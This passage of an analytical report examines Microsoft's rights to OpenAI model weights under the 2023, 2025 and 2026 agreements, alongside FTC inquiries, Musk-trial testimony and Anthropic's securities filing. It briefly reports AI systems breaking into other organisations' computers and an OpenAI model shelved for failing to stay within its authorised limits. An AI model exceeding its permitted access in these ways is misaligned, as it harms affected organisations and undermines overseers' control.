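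The investigation also covers OpenAI. According to Redmondmag's *Trump Administration Continues Sweeping FTC Prove into Microsoft* (2025), the agency was examining whether Microsoft had structured its investment to avoid antitrust review while gaining control over OpenAI's direction. It also wanted to know why Microsoft had cut funding for its own AI projects after investing. That cut would fit the view of the executives who saw no sense in "double-spending". They may well have worked for Microsoft, but the staff report does not identify their company.

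The agency later widened the inquiry. Bloomberg Government's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026) reported in February that at least half a dozen competitors had received demands for information about Microsoft's licensing and other practices. If the investigation leads to a court case, more of the OpenAI contracts might become public.

A separate FTC investigation, which the agency confirmed on 30 September 2026, covers OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. It concerns risks to consumers, whereas the 2024 study concerned the cloud partnerships (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). Its legal basis is the law against unfair and deceptive practices, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. The FTC has since subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for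 documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The documents about safeguards could include details of where the developers keep their weights, but the incidents behind the inquiry involved AI systems breaking into other organisations' computers, not partners copying models.

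## Microsoft's rights to OpenAI models under the 2025 and 2026 agreements

The FTC's documents end in September 2024. In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI published a summary of a new contract showing that Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's model weights, a point both regulators had left open.

OpenAI (2025) and Microsoft (2025) each posted the joint statement *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* on 28 October 2025. Microsoft supported OpenAI's conversion of its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a type of company that commits itself to a public purpose as well as to profit. Microsoft then held about 27% of the new company, worth roughly $135 billion. The companies also rewrote the terms of Microsoft's licence, and they amended them again on 27 April 2026. Neither contract is public, so outsiders have only the companies' short summaries and what people on both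 sides told reporters.

### AGI as a contract term

Before October 2025, Microsoft's rights depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI. The companies' 2019 contract became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. It defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to a news item on the trial, *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*. Nobody can measure that precisely, which makes it hard to use as a condition for ending a licence. The 2023 agreement reportedly used a financial test instead. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a report that AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

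According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, the clause let only OpenAI's board declare AGI. After a declaration, Microsoft could keep using existing models but risked losing access to anything OpenAI developed later. The contract also barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's research to develop AGI on its own.

The October agreement took the final decision on AGI away from OpenAI's board by requiring an independent expert panel to verify any declaration. The companies did not say who would choose the panel, what evidence it would see or which definition it would apply. The panel could only confirm or reject a declaration, so OpenAI still had to declare AGI first. This protected Microsoft from a premature declaration, and a late one would not have harmed it.

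### Models and products through 2032

The 2023 licence ran into 2030 and did not cover AGI. In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI extended Microsoft's rights to models and products through 2032 and added models made after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails".

The companies also wrote in the statement that Microsoft would keep exclusive IP rights "until Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)". This is compatible with rights that continue after AGI if AGI would have ended only the exclusivity. In that case, Microsoft could have used OpenAI's models through 2032 whether or not AGI had been reached, and OpenAI could also have licensed them to other companies after AGI.

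The guardrails are harder to interpret. Microsoft might be able to hold the weights of a post-AGI model but have to add filters and monitoring before selling access to it. OpenAI might be able to insist on security measures, such as confidential computing, before handing over the weights. Or OpenAI might be allowed to keep the model on machines it controls and give Microsoft only an interface, which would leave Microsoft without a copy of what could be the most valuable models the licence covers. The companies did not say who decides which guardrails are appropriate.

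Fortune summarized the clause as Microsoft retaining "access to OpenAI's technology", which leaves open whether Microsoft receives the files.

### Why leaving weights out of research IP helps Microsoft

The October statement set an earlier end date for what it called research IP, the confidential methods used to develop models and systems. Microsoft's rights to these would last until the expert panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

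The companies' definition of research IP excludes model architecture, model weights, inference code, fine-tuning code, and IP related to data-centre hardware and software. They said Microsoft "retains these non-Research IP rights".

Excluding model weights from research IP helps Microsoft rather than denying it rights to them, because its rights to research IP end earlier than its rights to models. The companies gave no separate end date for the excluded items, but weights are part of a model, so Microsoft's rights to them probably also last through 2032.

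Pulse 2.0, a business news site, wrongly reported that Microsoft would "continue to own" the architecture, weights and code. The October 2025 statement refers only to IP rights, and the companies' April 2026 statement calls the arrangement a licence. Neither suggests that OpenAI transferred ownership.

The excluded items include most of what a company needs for a usable copy of a model. With the architecture, weights and inference code, Microsoft could run a model on its own chips, and with the fine-tuning code it could adapt the model. If the files were encrypted, Microsoft would also need the key, though a right to use the weights would be of little use without it. A company that only sends requests to OpenAI's API has no use for inference code, so the list is the best evidence in the public terms that Microsoft's rights extend to the files themselves, not only to the model's outputs.

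### The puzzle of internal-only models

The statement's one example of research IP is "models intended for internal deployment or research only", but the statement also excludes model weights from research IP. A model consists largely of its weights, so the weights of an internal-only model seem to fall under both the example and the exclusion.

The most likely explanation is that "Beyond that", the phrase introducing the list of exclusions, means "apart from the internal-only models just mentioned". If so, a model's purpose determines how long Microsoft's rights to it last. Microsoft has rights through 2032 to the weights and code of models that OpenAI builds for customers. A model that OpenAI builds only for its own use counts entirely as research IP, including its weights, and Microsoft's rights to it end by 2030 at the latest.

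Alternatively, weights might always fall outside research IP, whatever the model is for. The example would then cover only the rest of an internal model, such as the training recipe and the lessons OpenAI's researchers drew from it. But the definition already covers confidential methods, so the example would add very little. Lawyers usually prefer a reading that gives every phrase some effect, which favours the explanation based on purpose. The contract itself may also be clear, and the ambiguity may come from the blog post that summarised it.

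The difference could amount to years. Suppose OpenAI had trained a model in 2027 purely for its own research, and the panel had verified AGI in the middle of 2028. If a model's purpose determines whether its weights count as research IP, Microsoft's rights to that model would have ended then. If weights are never research IP, Microsoft could have used them until the end of 2032, four and a half years longer.

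Purpose is also a difficult test to apply. Nearly every model is internal at first, because OpenAI has to test it before release. Training produces checkpoints that customers never use, and a developer may build a large model mainly to help train a smaller one that it sells. The companies did not say when a model's purpose becomes fixed or whether OpenAI must tell Microsoft that an internal model exists. OpenAI could put a model in the category with the earlier end date by keeping it for internal use, but it would then give up the revenue from selling it.

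### Building AGI with OpenAI's technology

The October agreement allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's IP to do so before OpenAI declared AGI, the resulting models would be subject to compute thresholds, which the companies described as "significantly larger than the size of systems used to train leading models today".

The companies gave no figure for the thresholds and did not say whether a threshold is a ceiling or a point at which further conditions apply. Either way, Microsoft could apparently use OpenAI's IP to build a model on the scale of the leading models of October 2025. It might do this by applying OpenAI's training methods, training OpenAI's weights further, or distilling an OpenAI model into one of its own. The statement does not mention any of these techniques, so the contract may allow some and forbid others.

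Microsoft has since introduced its own frontier models. In *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*, Sweezy (2026) linked these models to the rewritten partnership, which left Microsoft free to compete directly with OpenAI. The public terms do not show whether Microsoft used any OpenAI technology to build them.

Microsoft's rights "now exclude" OpenAI's consumer hardware, which suggests that the earlier licence could have covered it. It is unclear how the exclusion applies to a small model that runs inside a device, since it is both a model and part of a hardware product. Microsoft does, however, retain rights to data-centre hardware.

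Other changes in October affected how many companies might store the weights. OpenAI could develop products with third parties and run them on any cloud, except for API products, which had to stay on Azure. It could also offer API access to US national security customers on any cloud. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

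OpenAI also became free to publish the weights of models that meet certain capability criteria. The earlier contract presumably restricted this, which fits the guess that one of the CMA's redacted sentences was a ban on public release.

### The dispute over Amazon

On 27 February 2026, four months after the October agreement, OpenAI and Amazon announced a deal that tested that agreement's limits. Amazon would invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, with $15 billion initially and $35 billion once undisclosed conditions were met. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, would be the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, which is a platform, not a model. Businesses use it to build and manage AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks with many steps.

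OpenAI and Amazon also agreed to develop a "stateful runtime" for agents on Bedrock. A stateful system keeps track of an agent's progress and can resume a task after an interruption. This mattered because Microsoft's exclusivity covered *stateless* APIs, which treat each request separately, so the customer's software has to send any relevant history every time.

On the day of the Amazon announcement, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that Azure would remain the exclusive cloud for stateless access to OpenAI's models (Microsoft, 2026). Azure would host any stateless calls to those models that resulted from OpenAI's work with Amazon, and would continue to host Frontier. Microsoft's exclusive licence was unchanged, as were the definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it.

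Together, the announcements suggest that Amazon's machines would store an agent's memory and Microsoft's would run the model, so Amazon could sell the service without holding any OpenAI weights. A newsletter article, *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS*, noted that the distinction between stateful and stateless systems served a legal purpose, because the runtime fell outside Microsoft's exclusive right. But the boundary was hard to draw in practice, because a system that remembers an agent's progress still has to call a model at each step, and each call may look like an ordinary stateless request.

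In March the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was considering legal action. TechSpot, citing that report, quoted a person familiar with Microsoft's position as saying, "We know our contract, and we'll sue them if they breach it". The accounts differed on what the contract required. Techzine reported that Microsoft argued all access to OpenAI's models had to go through Azure. Carey (2026) reported in *Microsoft Considers Legal Action Over $50 Billion Amazon-OpenAI Cloud Deal* that Microsoft's official reply cited the February statement, which claimed exclusivity only for stateless APIs.

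MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Microsoft Weighs Legal Action as OpenAI Deepens AWS Partnership* reported that Microsoft thought the Amazon deal might violate the "spirit, if not the letter" of its contract with OpenAI. If that was Microsoft's view, it may have doubted that it would win in court. The TechCrunch article *OpenAI ends Microsoft legal peril over its $50B Amazon deal* presented Microsoft's position as stronger. According to the article, OpenAI had no right to make AWS the only seller of Frontier, and the contract may have ruled out any sale through AWS.

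When the companies changed their contract in April, Foley (2026) noted in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that Microsoft had never sued. By the end of July, Amazon had completed its $50 billion investment in OpenAI and held about 5% of the company, according to a Financial Times report cited in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*.

### The amendment of April 2026

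OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) announced the amendment on 27 April in another joint statement. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's IP for models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI can now sell all its products on any cloud. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue, while OpenAI continues to pay Microsoft a share through 2030, up to a total cap.

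Much of the press coverage concerned sales. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026), for example, described the end of Microsoft's exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models. Without that exclusivity, OpenAI can also grant another company a licence as broad as Microsoft's, though the April statement does not say that it has. Amazon could sell OpenAI's models under a much narrower agreement that gave it no right to use the weights for its own purposes.

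Microsoft remains OpenAI's "primary cloud partner", and OpenAI's products must launch first on Azure unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support the features they need. Under a literal reading, Microsoft must be both unable and unwilling to support those features before a product can launch elsewhere first. The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology* changed "and" to "or", which is probably what the companies meant. The companies did not explain how long a product must be on Azure before it appears on another cloud, so "first" could mean months earlier or earlier on the same day.

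The Azure-first rule resembles the parity clauses the FTC described, but it gives the cloud partner a stronger position. OpenAI would find it hard to launch a powerful model first on a rival cloud, even a more secure one, though it could still choose not to sell the model at all.

Microsoft now has less reason to object when OpenAI's models spread to other clouds, because it earns money from those sales until OpenAI's payments to it reach the cap. *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal*, a Financial Times article that ran in The Irish Times, cites a person familiar with the matter who said Microsoft receives 20% of what OpenAI earns from its products, including sales on Amazon's and Google's clouds.

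### How much of the AGI clause has gone

Many outlets reported that the April amendment ended the AGI clause, but the joint statement does not mention AGI. The evidence in the statement is a phrase saying that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft will continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concluded from this that the clause was dead, "as far as I can tell". The Financial Times also reported that the companies had scrapped the clause, and quoted a person familiar with Microsoft's position: "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty".

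Verdict's *Microsoft, OpenAI revise partnership to end exclusive AI model rights* reported more narrowly that the companies removed OpenAI's right to stop its payments on reaching AGI. The official text supports only that claim. Under the October agreement, AGI would also have ended Microsoft's exclusivity and its rights to research IP, and the compute thresholds applied only until OpenAI declared AGI.

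The exclusivity no longer matters because Microsoft gave it up in April. The joint statement does not say whether verified AGI would still end Microsoft's rights to research IP or what happened to the compute thresholds. The unnamed source's reference to certainty suggests that nothing in the new contract depends on AGI, but the source had an interest in presenting the deal as a success for Microsoft.

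From October 2025, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would have continued after AGI, so by April 2026 the main things at risk were its exclusivity, its share of revenue and its rights to OpenAI's research methods. The Financial Times exaggerated the risk when it wrote that the AGI clause could have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's technology, though that was a real danger under the 2023 terms. The Next Web reported that Microsoft had been responsible for determining whether OpenAI had reached AGI, but according to the October statement, OpenAI would have made the declaration and the expert panel would have verified it.

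### OpenAI winds down its research transfers

OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had "established a wind-down process to no longer transfer frontier research IP" to Microsoft, except for what Microsoft needs to commercialise the technology. The joint statement does not include this remark.

OpenAI's remark about winding down transfers of frontier research to Microsoft implies that Microsoft had been receiving such research, not just holding an unused right to it. It is unclear from the remark what OpenAI transferred. Under the October definition, research IP could include training methods and internal-only models, so OpenAI might have transferred only documents and code, or some weights as well.

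The commercialisation exception probably protects Microsoft's ability to sell and adapt released models. To run a model, Microsoft needs its weights, architecture and inference code, but does not need to know how OpenAI trained it. The October definition excluded all three from research IP. If that definition still applies, the wind-down does not affect the transfer of released models.

Internal-only models are the most likely to be affected, because neither company sells them and Microsoft seems unlikely to need them for commercial purposes. OpenAI would presumably stop sending them to Microsoft after the wind-down, although the October agreement had given Microsoft rights to them until verified AGI or through 2030.

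OpenAI did not say when the wind-down would finish or whether Microsoft must return or delete what it has already received, though Microsoft could hardly return knowledge its engineers have absorbed. Microsoft praised the new agreement's "greater predictability" in its comment to the Financial Times, but the article includes no confirmation of the wind-down from Microsoft. It is unclear whether Microsoft gave up its right to the research or only agreed that OpenAI could stop sending it.

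### What happens after 2032

The Financial Times article also reported that Microsoft would retain a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models *after* 2032, but both companies announced one *through* 2032. The newspaper gave no source for its version.

The simplest explanation is a writing or editing error. The companies published the same wording on the same day, and The Next Web, Verdict and Foley all gave 2032 as the end of the licence. The newspaper is unlikely to have meant that the licence would be exclusive until 2032 and non-exclusive afterwards, because under the joint statement it is already non-exclusive.

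Both versions could be correct if Microsoft's rights to new models end in 2032 but it can keep using the models it has already licensed. The earlier AGI clause would reportedly have similarly let Microsoft keep using existing models after losing access to later ones. No public document confirms such a term in the current contract, so the official date is more reliable.

If the licence does end completely, then from 1 January 2033 Microsoft would have no right under it to use OpenAI's models, but it would not automatically lose any copies it held. Neither joint statement mentions deletion, and OpenAI could not reliably verify it. By then, however, models from 2032 may be worth much less than newer ones.

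There is no good evidence that Microsoft and OpenAI revised their terms again in July 2026. In *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*, dated 28 July, Malik (2026) wrote that the companies had revised their partnership "again". But he cited no new document, and the terms he listed match the April amendment: a non-exclusive licence through 2032, sales on any cloud, launches on Azure first and capped payments through 2030. The article appears to be a late account of the April deal.

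### Rights to five kinds of technology

Microsoft's rights under the three sets of terms depend on the kind of technology. "Probably" marks an inference from incomplete public terms.

| OpenAI technology | 2023 terms | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | Probably within the exclusive licence, which ran into 2030 | Rights through 2032, exclusive until AGI; weights and inference code outside research IP | Non-exclusive licence through 2032 |
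| Internal-only model | Unknown, because the CMA did not publish what the licence covered | Research IP: rights until verified AGI or through 2030 | Not in the joint statement; OpenAI is probably ending any transfers |
| Post-AGI model | No licence; OpenAI kept exclusive rights | Rights through 2032 "with appropriate safety guardrails" | Probably still within the licence through 2032; no mention of guardrails |
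| Training method | Probably within the licence, but Microsoft could not use OpenAI's research to build AGI | Research IP: rights until verified AGI or through 2030, with compute thresholds on its use to build AGI | OpenAI is ending transfers, except what Microsoft needs to commercialise |
| Hardware product | Probably within the licence | No rights to consumer hardware; Microsoft keeps rights to data-centre hardware IP | Not in the joint statement; probably unchanged |

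Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's released models have been fairly stable. They are no longer exclusive but last two years longer, and Microsoft has probably been entitled to use the models OpenAI sells under all three sets of terms. Its rights to OpenAI's unreleased work have changed more, first with the 2030 limit and then with the wind-down.

### A model that OpenAI decides not to release

A model that OpenAI builds for customers and then holds back doesn't fit neatly into these categories. In September, Reuters (2026) described such a case in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but dropped the plan because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

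The October 2025 definition of research IP refers to models "intended" for internal use only. OpenAI originally intended to release GPT-6.1 Astra. If the classification depends on that original intention, the model is not research IP and Microsoft's licence covers it through 2032. If it depends on the model's current status, the model has become research IP, and OpenAI could refuse to transfer it under the wind-down. The contract may contain a clearer test, such as a list of models or a date on which OpenAI must notify Microsoft, but the public terms do not.

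Microsoft could argue that it has a licence to OpenAI's models and that a delayed launch does not change this. OpenAI could reply that Microsoft doesn't need the weights of a model that neither company is selling. OpenAI's argument seems stronger if it never plans to sell the model, and Microsoft's seems stronger if OpenAI expects to release the model after further work.

The public terms mention safety only once in connection with Microsoft's licence, in the guardrails for models made after AGI. They don't give OpenAI a general right to withhold an earlier model from Microsoft because it is dangerous, or specify whether Microsoft could sell a model that OpenAI had judged unsafe to release. The full contract probably addresses this, since the CMA found that the 2023 terms placed several restrictions on how each company could use OpenAI's IP.

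OpenAI may also have loaded a copy of the weights onto Azure, or given one to Microsoft, for testing before it decided to shelve the model. A product that launches first on Azure needs testing there beforehand, and reports of the decision appeared only days before the month in which the model was due for release. No public evidence confirms that either happened, and OpenAI might have stopped its preparations much earlier.

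### What the public terms leave out

The joint statements are summaries that the companies wrote for investors, customers and the press. The contract would take precedence in any dispute, and it may define "models", "products" and "research" in ways that change the conclusions above. In the quarrel over Amazon, for example, much depended on the word "stateless".

Neither statement explains how Microsoft receives the weights. OpenAI might send the files to storage that Microsoft controls or load them onto Azure machines that OpenAI's staff administer. The statements also do not say whether Microsoft gets a model when training ends, shortly before launch or only on request. They do not mention encryption keys, limits on which employees may read the files, or a duty to keep the files from Microsoft's own AI developers. Microsoft could have a full legal right to a model for months before it had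 a usable copy.

More of the contract may become public if OpenAI sells shares on the stock market. Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, reported on 8 June that the company had submitted a draft registration statement to the US Securities and Exchange Commission but had not decided when to go ahead. The draft is confidential. A public version would normally have to include OpenAI's most important contracts, though the company could ask to withhold sensitive terms.

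## What court records, securities filings and executives' statements add

Two years before the October 2025 statement, Microsoft's chief executive described the company's rights to OpenAI's technology in much broader terms. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, Microsoft needed to reassure its customers because it had built many of its AI products on OpenAI's models.

Nadella (2023) wrote that day in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* that a long-term agreement gave Microsoft "full access to everything we need to deliver on our innovation agenda". On 20 November, Nadella (2023) posted that Altman, his co-founder Greg Brockman and some of their colleagues would join Microsoft to lead a new research team. He also told Bloomberg that "surprises are bad", and Jones (2023) reported that Nadella wanted Microsoft to have a bigger role in OpenAI's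 governance.

Nadella went further in a 2023 interview for the podcast *On With Kara Swisher*. He said customers need not worry if OpenAI disappeared tomorrow, because Microsoft had "all of the rights to continue the innovation". Microsoft also had the people, computing power and data, he said, to keep serving the product and continue the two companies' joint work alone. He added that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them", according to Windows Report's *Microsoft confident of its AI setup, CEO says, not reliant on OpenAI*. "Below" fits Azure, where OpenAI's models ran, and "above" fits products such as Copilot. Microsoft could have been in both positions without a copy of the weights that it could run alone.

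### If OpenAI had disappeared

To keep serving OpenAI's existing models, Microsoft would have needed a legal right to use them and a usable copy of each. It had the hardware, because OpenAI had to host all its models on Azure, and it probably had the right under its exclusive licence. It is less certain that Microsoft had the weights, code and keys, because the CMA's published decision does not establish whether OpenAI had delivered them. Nadella did not mention them when he listed people, computing power and data, though he may have meant to include them when he said "we have everything".

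Even without a separate copy, Microsoft would have been well placed. The models would have kept running on its machines for a while, and as the machines' owner it could have tried to take over the administrator accounts. This would have been much easier if its engineers already knew how the system worked.

To "continue the innovation", Microsoft would also have needed training code, data, OpenAI's methods and researchers able to use them. There is some evidence that Microsoft had the methods, because OpenAI later wound down its research transfers, which implies that it had been making them. But Nadella's statement that Microsoft had "all the IP rights" was too broad, because the 2023 licence did not cover AGI. Since OpenAI's declared purpose was to build AGI, Microsoft could not lawfully have continued all of OpenAI's work unless the contract made an exception for OpenAI's collapse.

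Such exceptions exist in the software business. A customer that depends on a supplier's program may have the supplier deposit the source code with a third party, who releases it if the supplier fails. The joint statements of 2025 and 2026 mention no such arrangement for OpenAI's weights or code, although the full contract could contain one.

The public terms do not confirm Nadella's claim about data, since the October 2025 statement did not list training data among the things Microsoft had rights to. OpenAI trained its models on Azure, so the data probably passed through Microsoft's storage, but storing it would not have given Microsoft a right to use it. Nadella may also have meant data that Microsoft collected itself.

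His claim to have the people depended partly on hires that never happened, because Altman soon returned to OpenAI. Microsoft already had many AI researchers, but four months later it hired almost all of Inflection's team, which suggests it still wanted more people who could build frontier models.

### Nadella's testimony in *Musk v. OpenAI*

In May 2026 Nadella testified about the partnership under oath. Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI, had sued OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft in federal court in Oakland, California. Musk argued that OpenAI had abandoned the charitable purpose for which he gave it money, and that Microsoft had helped.

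Nadella testified that Microsoft was "outsourcing essentially a lot of the core IP development" and had taken on "a massive dependency on OpenAI", according to GeekWire, which followed the hearing on the court's audio stream. He said he had wanted to make sure that Microsoft had access to the IP the partnership produced and that it kept building its own knowledge and capabilities.

In this account he is less confident than he was in 2023. The two accounts are compatible if Microsoft depended on OpenAI for new models but had rights to existing ones. They are harder to reconcile on whether Microsoft could simply have carried on alone, because a company that has outsourced much of its core development is likely to lack some of the people and experience needed to take it over.

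The testimony also helps explain why Microsoft had the computing power. Nadella called the investment a "one-way door" because Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself. It had to divert scarce resources from its own AI teams. Those teams could have used the machines built for OpenAI if OpenAI had collapsed, but they had already spent years with less computing power than they might have had.

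Musk's lawyer presented an internal email from April 2022 in which Nadella wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM used Microsoft's operating system in its personal computers in the 1980s, but Microsoft remained free to sell the system to other manufacturers and eventually became the more powerful company. The email is good evidence of what Nadella feared, because he wrote it for colleagues, years before the trial. A company with that fear would probably bargain hard for rights to the models themselves, but the email does not show that Microsoft obtained them.

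California Insider's *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership With OpenAI* described Microsoft's $13 billion as invested in "a series of intellectual property licensing agreements". The wording is the reporter's, but it fits Nadella's account of what he wanted from the deal. One of those agreements may have been an exclusive licence to GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Microsoft's lawyer listed that licence among the partnership's milestones and dated it to 2020. OpenAI was by then offering other customers access to GPT-3 through its API, so an exclusive licence presumably gave Microsoft more than API access. It could have covered the weights and code, or a right to build the model into products on terms that nobody else could get.

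Nadella also told jurors that the agreements gave Microsoft broad access to OpenAI's technology but not operational control, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Nadella's Courtroom Defense Highlights Microsoft's Deep Stake in OpenAI* (2026). Musk's lawyers disputed this distinction throughout the trial. "Operational control" here seems to mean control over how OpenAI ran its business, not who could log in to its servers. Nadella had a legal interest in distinguishing access from control, because Musk's case against Microsoft was stronger if Microsoft had directed OpenAI's decisions. He had less reason to play down the access, which Microsoft had paid for and mentioned openly to its customers.

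The trial made public some details that the companies had kept out of earlier documents. Quartz (2026) confirmed that Microsoft invested $2 billion in 2021, a figure the CMA had redacted. Nadella's testimony revealed that he had opposed Diane Greene and Bing Gordon as OpenAI directors in November 2023. Their names had been redacted from the court's public records. He objected to their ties to Google and Amazon. He said that OpenAI's insiders had asked for his views and that its board could have ignored them.

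A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board projected a return of $92 billion on the company's $13 billion investment. That return depended on OpenAI's success, whereas the IP rights gave Microsoft some protection if OpenAI failed. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft corporate development executive, testified that the company had collected about $9.5 billion in revenue through the relationship. GeekWire cited a report in The Information that OpenAI's remaining revenue-share payments to Microsoft are capped at $38 billion, a figure the companies had left out of their April announcement.

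On 18 May the jury rejected Musk's claims because he had sued too late, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*. The verdict therefore does not settle how far Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology extended.

### Anthropic's registration statement

A company that wants to sell shares to the US public must file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, describing its business and main risks. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft. It filed publicly on 26 October.

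The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes Class N shares, which carry no votes except where the law requires them and whose holders are "primarily strategic business partners". The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Google and Amazon are among these holders. If a partner sells its shares to an unrelated buyer, they generally become ordinary voting shares.

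Anthropic's founders will together hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters after the offering, and a trust that Anthropic set up to protect its public purpose can choose a majority of the directors. Amazon and Google therefore cannot use their shares to make Anthropic hand over its weights. Any right they have to a copy must come from a contract, as the CMA's decisions also suggested.

Anthropic also disclosed that it had delayed pre-training a new frontier model for more than a month so that it could first strengthen its protections against theft of model weights and other IP, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures*. Doing this before training makes sense because the checkpoints saved during training also need protection.

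Hindustan Times did not report where Anthropic had found its protections inadequate. Anthropic trains on rented machines, so the improvements may have required a cloud company's help, but they could also have involved Anthropic's own software, accounts or staff. Either way, the delay is stronger evidence of concern than a general warning. Anthropic told investors that such pauses can postpone revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

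In the filing, Anthropic also warned in general terms that hackers could gain access to confidential information, including its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It named state-backed attackers and company insiders as possible culprits, and warned that someone might get a job at Anthropic under a false identity or pressure an employee to share information.

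NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* summarises Anthropic's warning about cloud companies as one about competition. Anthropic relies on Microsoft, Amazon, Google and the chip company Broadcom for computing infrastructure, and the large cloud companies sell AI models of their own. They could favour those models in pricing, placement or the allocation of scarce computing capacity. Neither of the two warnings clearly covers a cloud administrator who copied Claude's weights, because that person would be neither an outside hacker nor an Anthropic employee. However, the newspapers picked out only a few of the risk factors, which take up more than 90 of the filing's 335 pages.

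### Names in other companies' filings

Registration statements can also help identify hosts. The Wall Street Journal, in a passage thezvi quoted, reported that Anthropic had committed to spend $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft, and up to $86 billion on Nvidia chips from two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda. These commitments narrow the list of likely hosts but do not show which of the companies have received weights.

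Anthropic also agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, which develops the rival Grok models, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. The payments should reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected to happen in December 2026.

In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors found an earlier, smaller agreement between the two companies in SpaceX's prospectus. It was worth $1.25 billion a month for capacity in two groups of data centres, and either side could cancel on 90 days' notice. If that term still applies, SpaceX, which is also a competitor, could stop working with Anthropic within three months, and Anthropic would have to make sure that no weights remained on SpaceX's machines.

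Such disclosures are patchy. Cape Fear Advisors noted that CoreWeave, another cloud company, had announced a multi-year deal with Anthropic, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, in a press release but had not mentioned it in any securities filing. A company generally has to disclose a contract only if it matters to its own investors. A large host can therefore leave out an agreement that is small relative to its business, even if that agreement puts a complete copy of a frontier model on its machines.

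### OpenAI's filing is still confidential

OpenAI submitted its draft registration statement on 22 May 2026, according to SmartAsset. Altman has since said the company will not go public in 2026. OpenAI has to publish the statement at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors, so its full risk factors may remain private until 2027 or later.

OpenAI told investors in a private funding round that Microsoft provided "a substantial portion of our financing and compute" and that OpenAI's business could suffer if Microsoft changed or ended the partnership. CNBC obtained the document containing these statements, and Mint's *OpenAI warns Microsoft could be a ‘risk factor’ in its business* relayed its contents. An OpenAI spokesperson called the warning a standard legal disclosure and said that similar language had been in place for years.

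Nadella worried about relying on OpenAI for models, while OpenAI warned investors about relying on Microsoft for computing power. The two companies also compete. Mint reported that Microsoft added OpenAI to the list of competitors in its annual report in 2024, alongside Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta. Microsoft was by then licensed to use OpenAI's models.

### How much weight each statement can bear

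Witnesses who lie under oath risk prosecution, and opposing lawyers can confront them with documents, as Musk's lawyers did with the IBM email. But witnesses answer the questions lawyers ask. The lawyers in this trial were arguing about OpenAI's charitable purpose and Microsoft's influence, so a witness who described "access" to IP did not have to say whether that meant a licence, an API or a file.

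Lawyers and auditors review securities filings. Once a registration statement takes effect, investors who lose money because of a material falsehood in it can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. Anthropic's October filing had not yet taken effect, and its cover warned that it was incomplete and could change. The threat of lawsuits also encourages companies to list even remote risks, so a warning that someone could steal a model is weak evidence that anyone has. By contrast, Anthropic reported the delay to its training run as something that had happened.

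Nadella's interview deserves the least weight. US securities law prohibits a chief executive from misleading investors in an interview, but a phrase like "we have everything" is too vague to prove false. He was also speaking during a crisis and needed to keep customers.

Even so, his narrower claim, that Microsoft could keep serving the product, is believable. Customers would have found out within hours if it was wrong, and it is consistent with the licence and with the models running on Azure. By November 2023, Microsoft probably either held usable copies of the OpenAI models it sold or could have obtained them quickly from its own machines. The claim that it could have developed their successors alone is much more doubtful, given what Nadella later said under oath.

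## Where Claude and OpenAI models are trained: evidence from computing contracts

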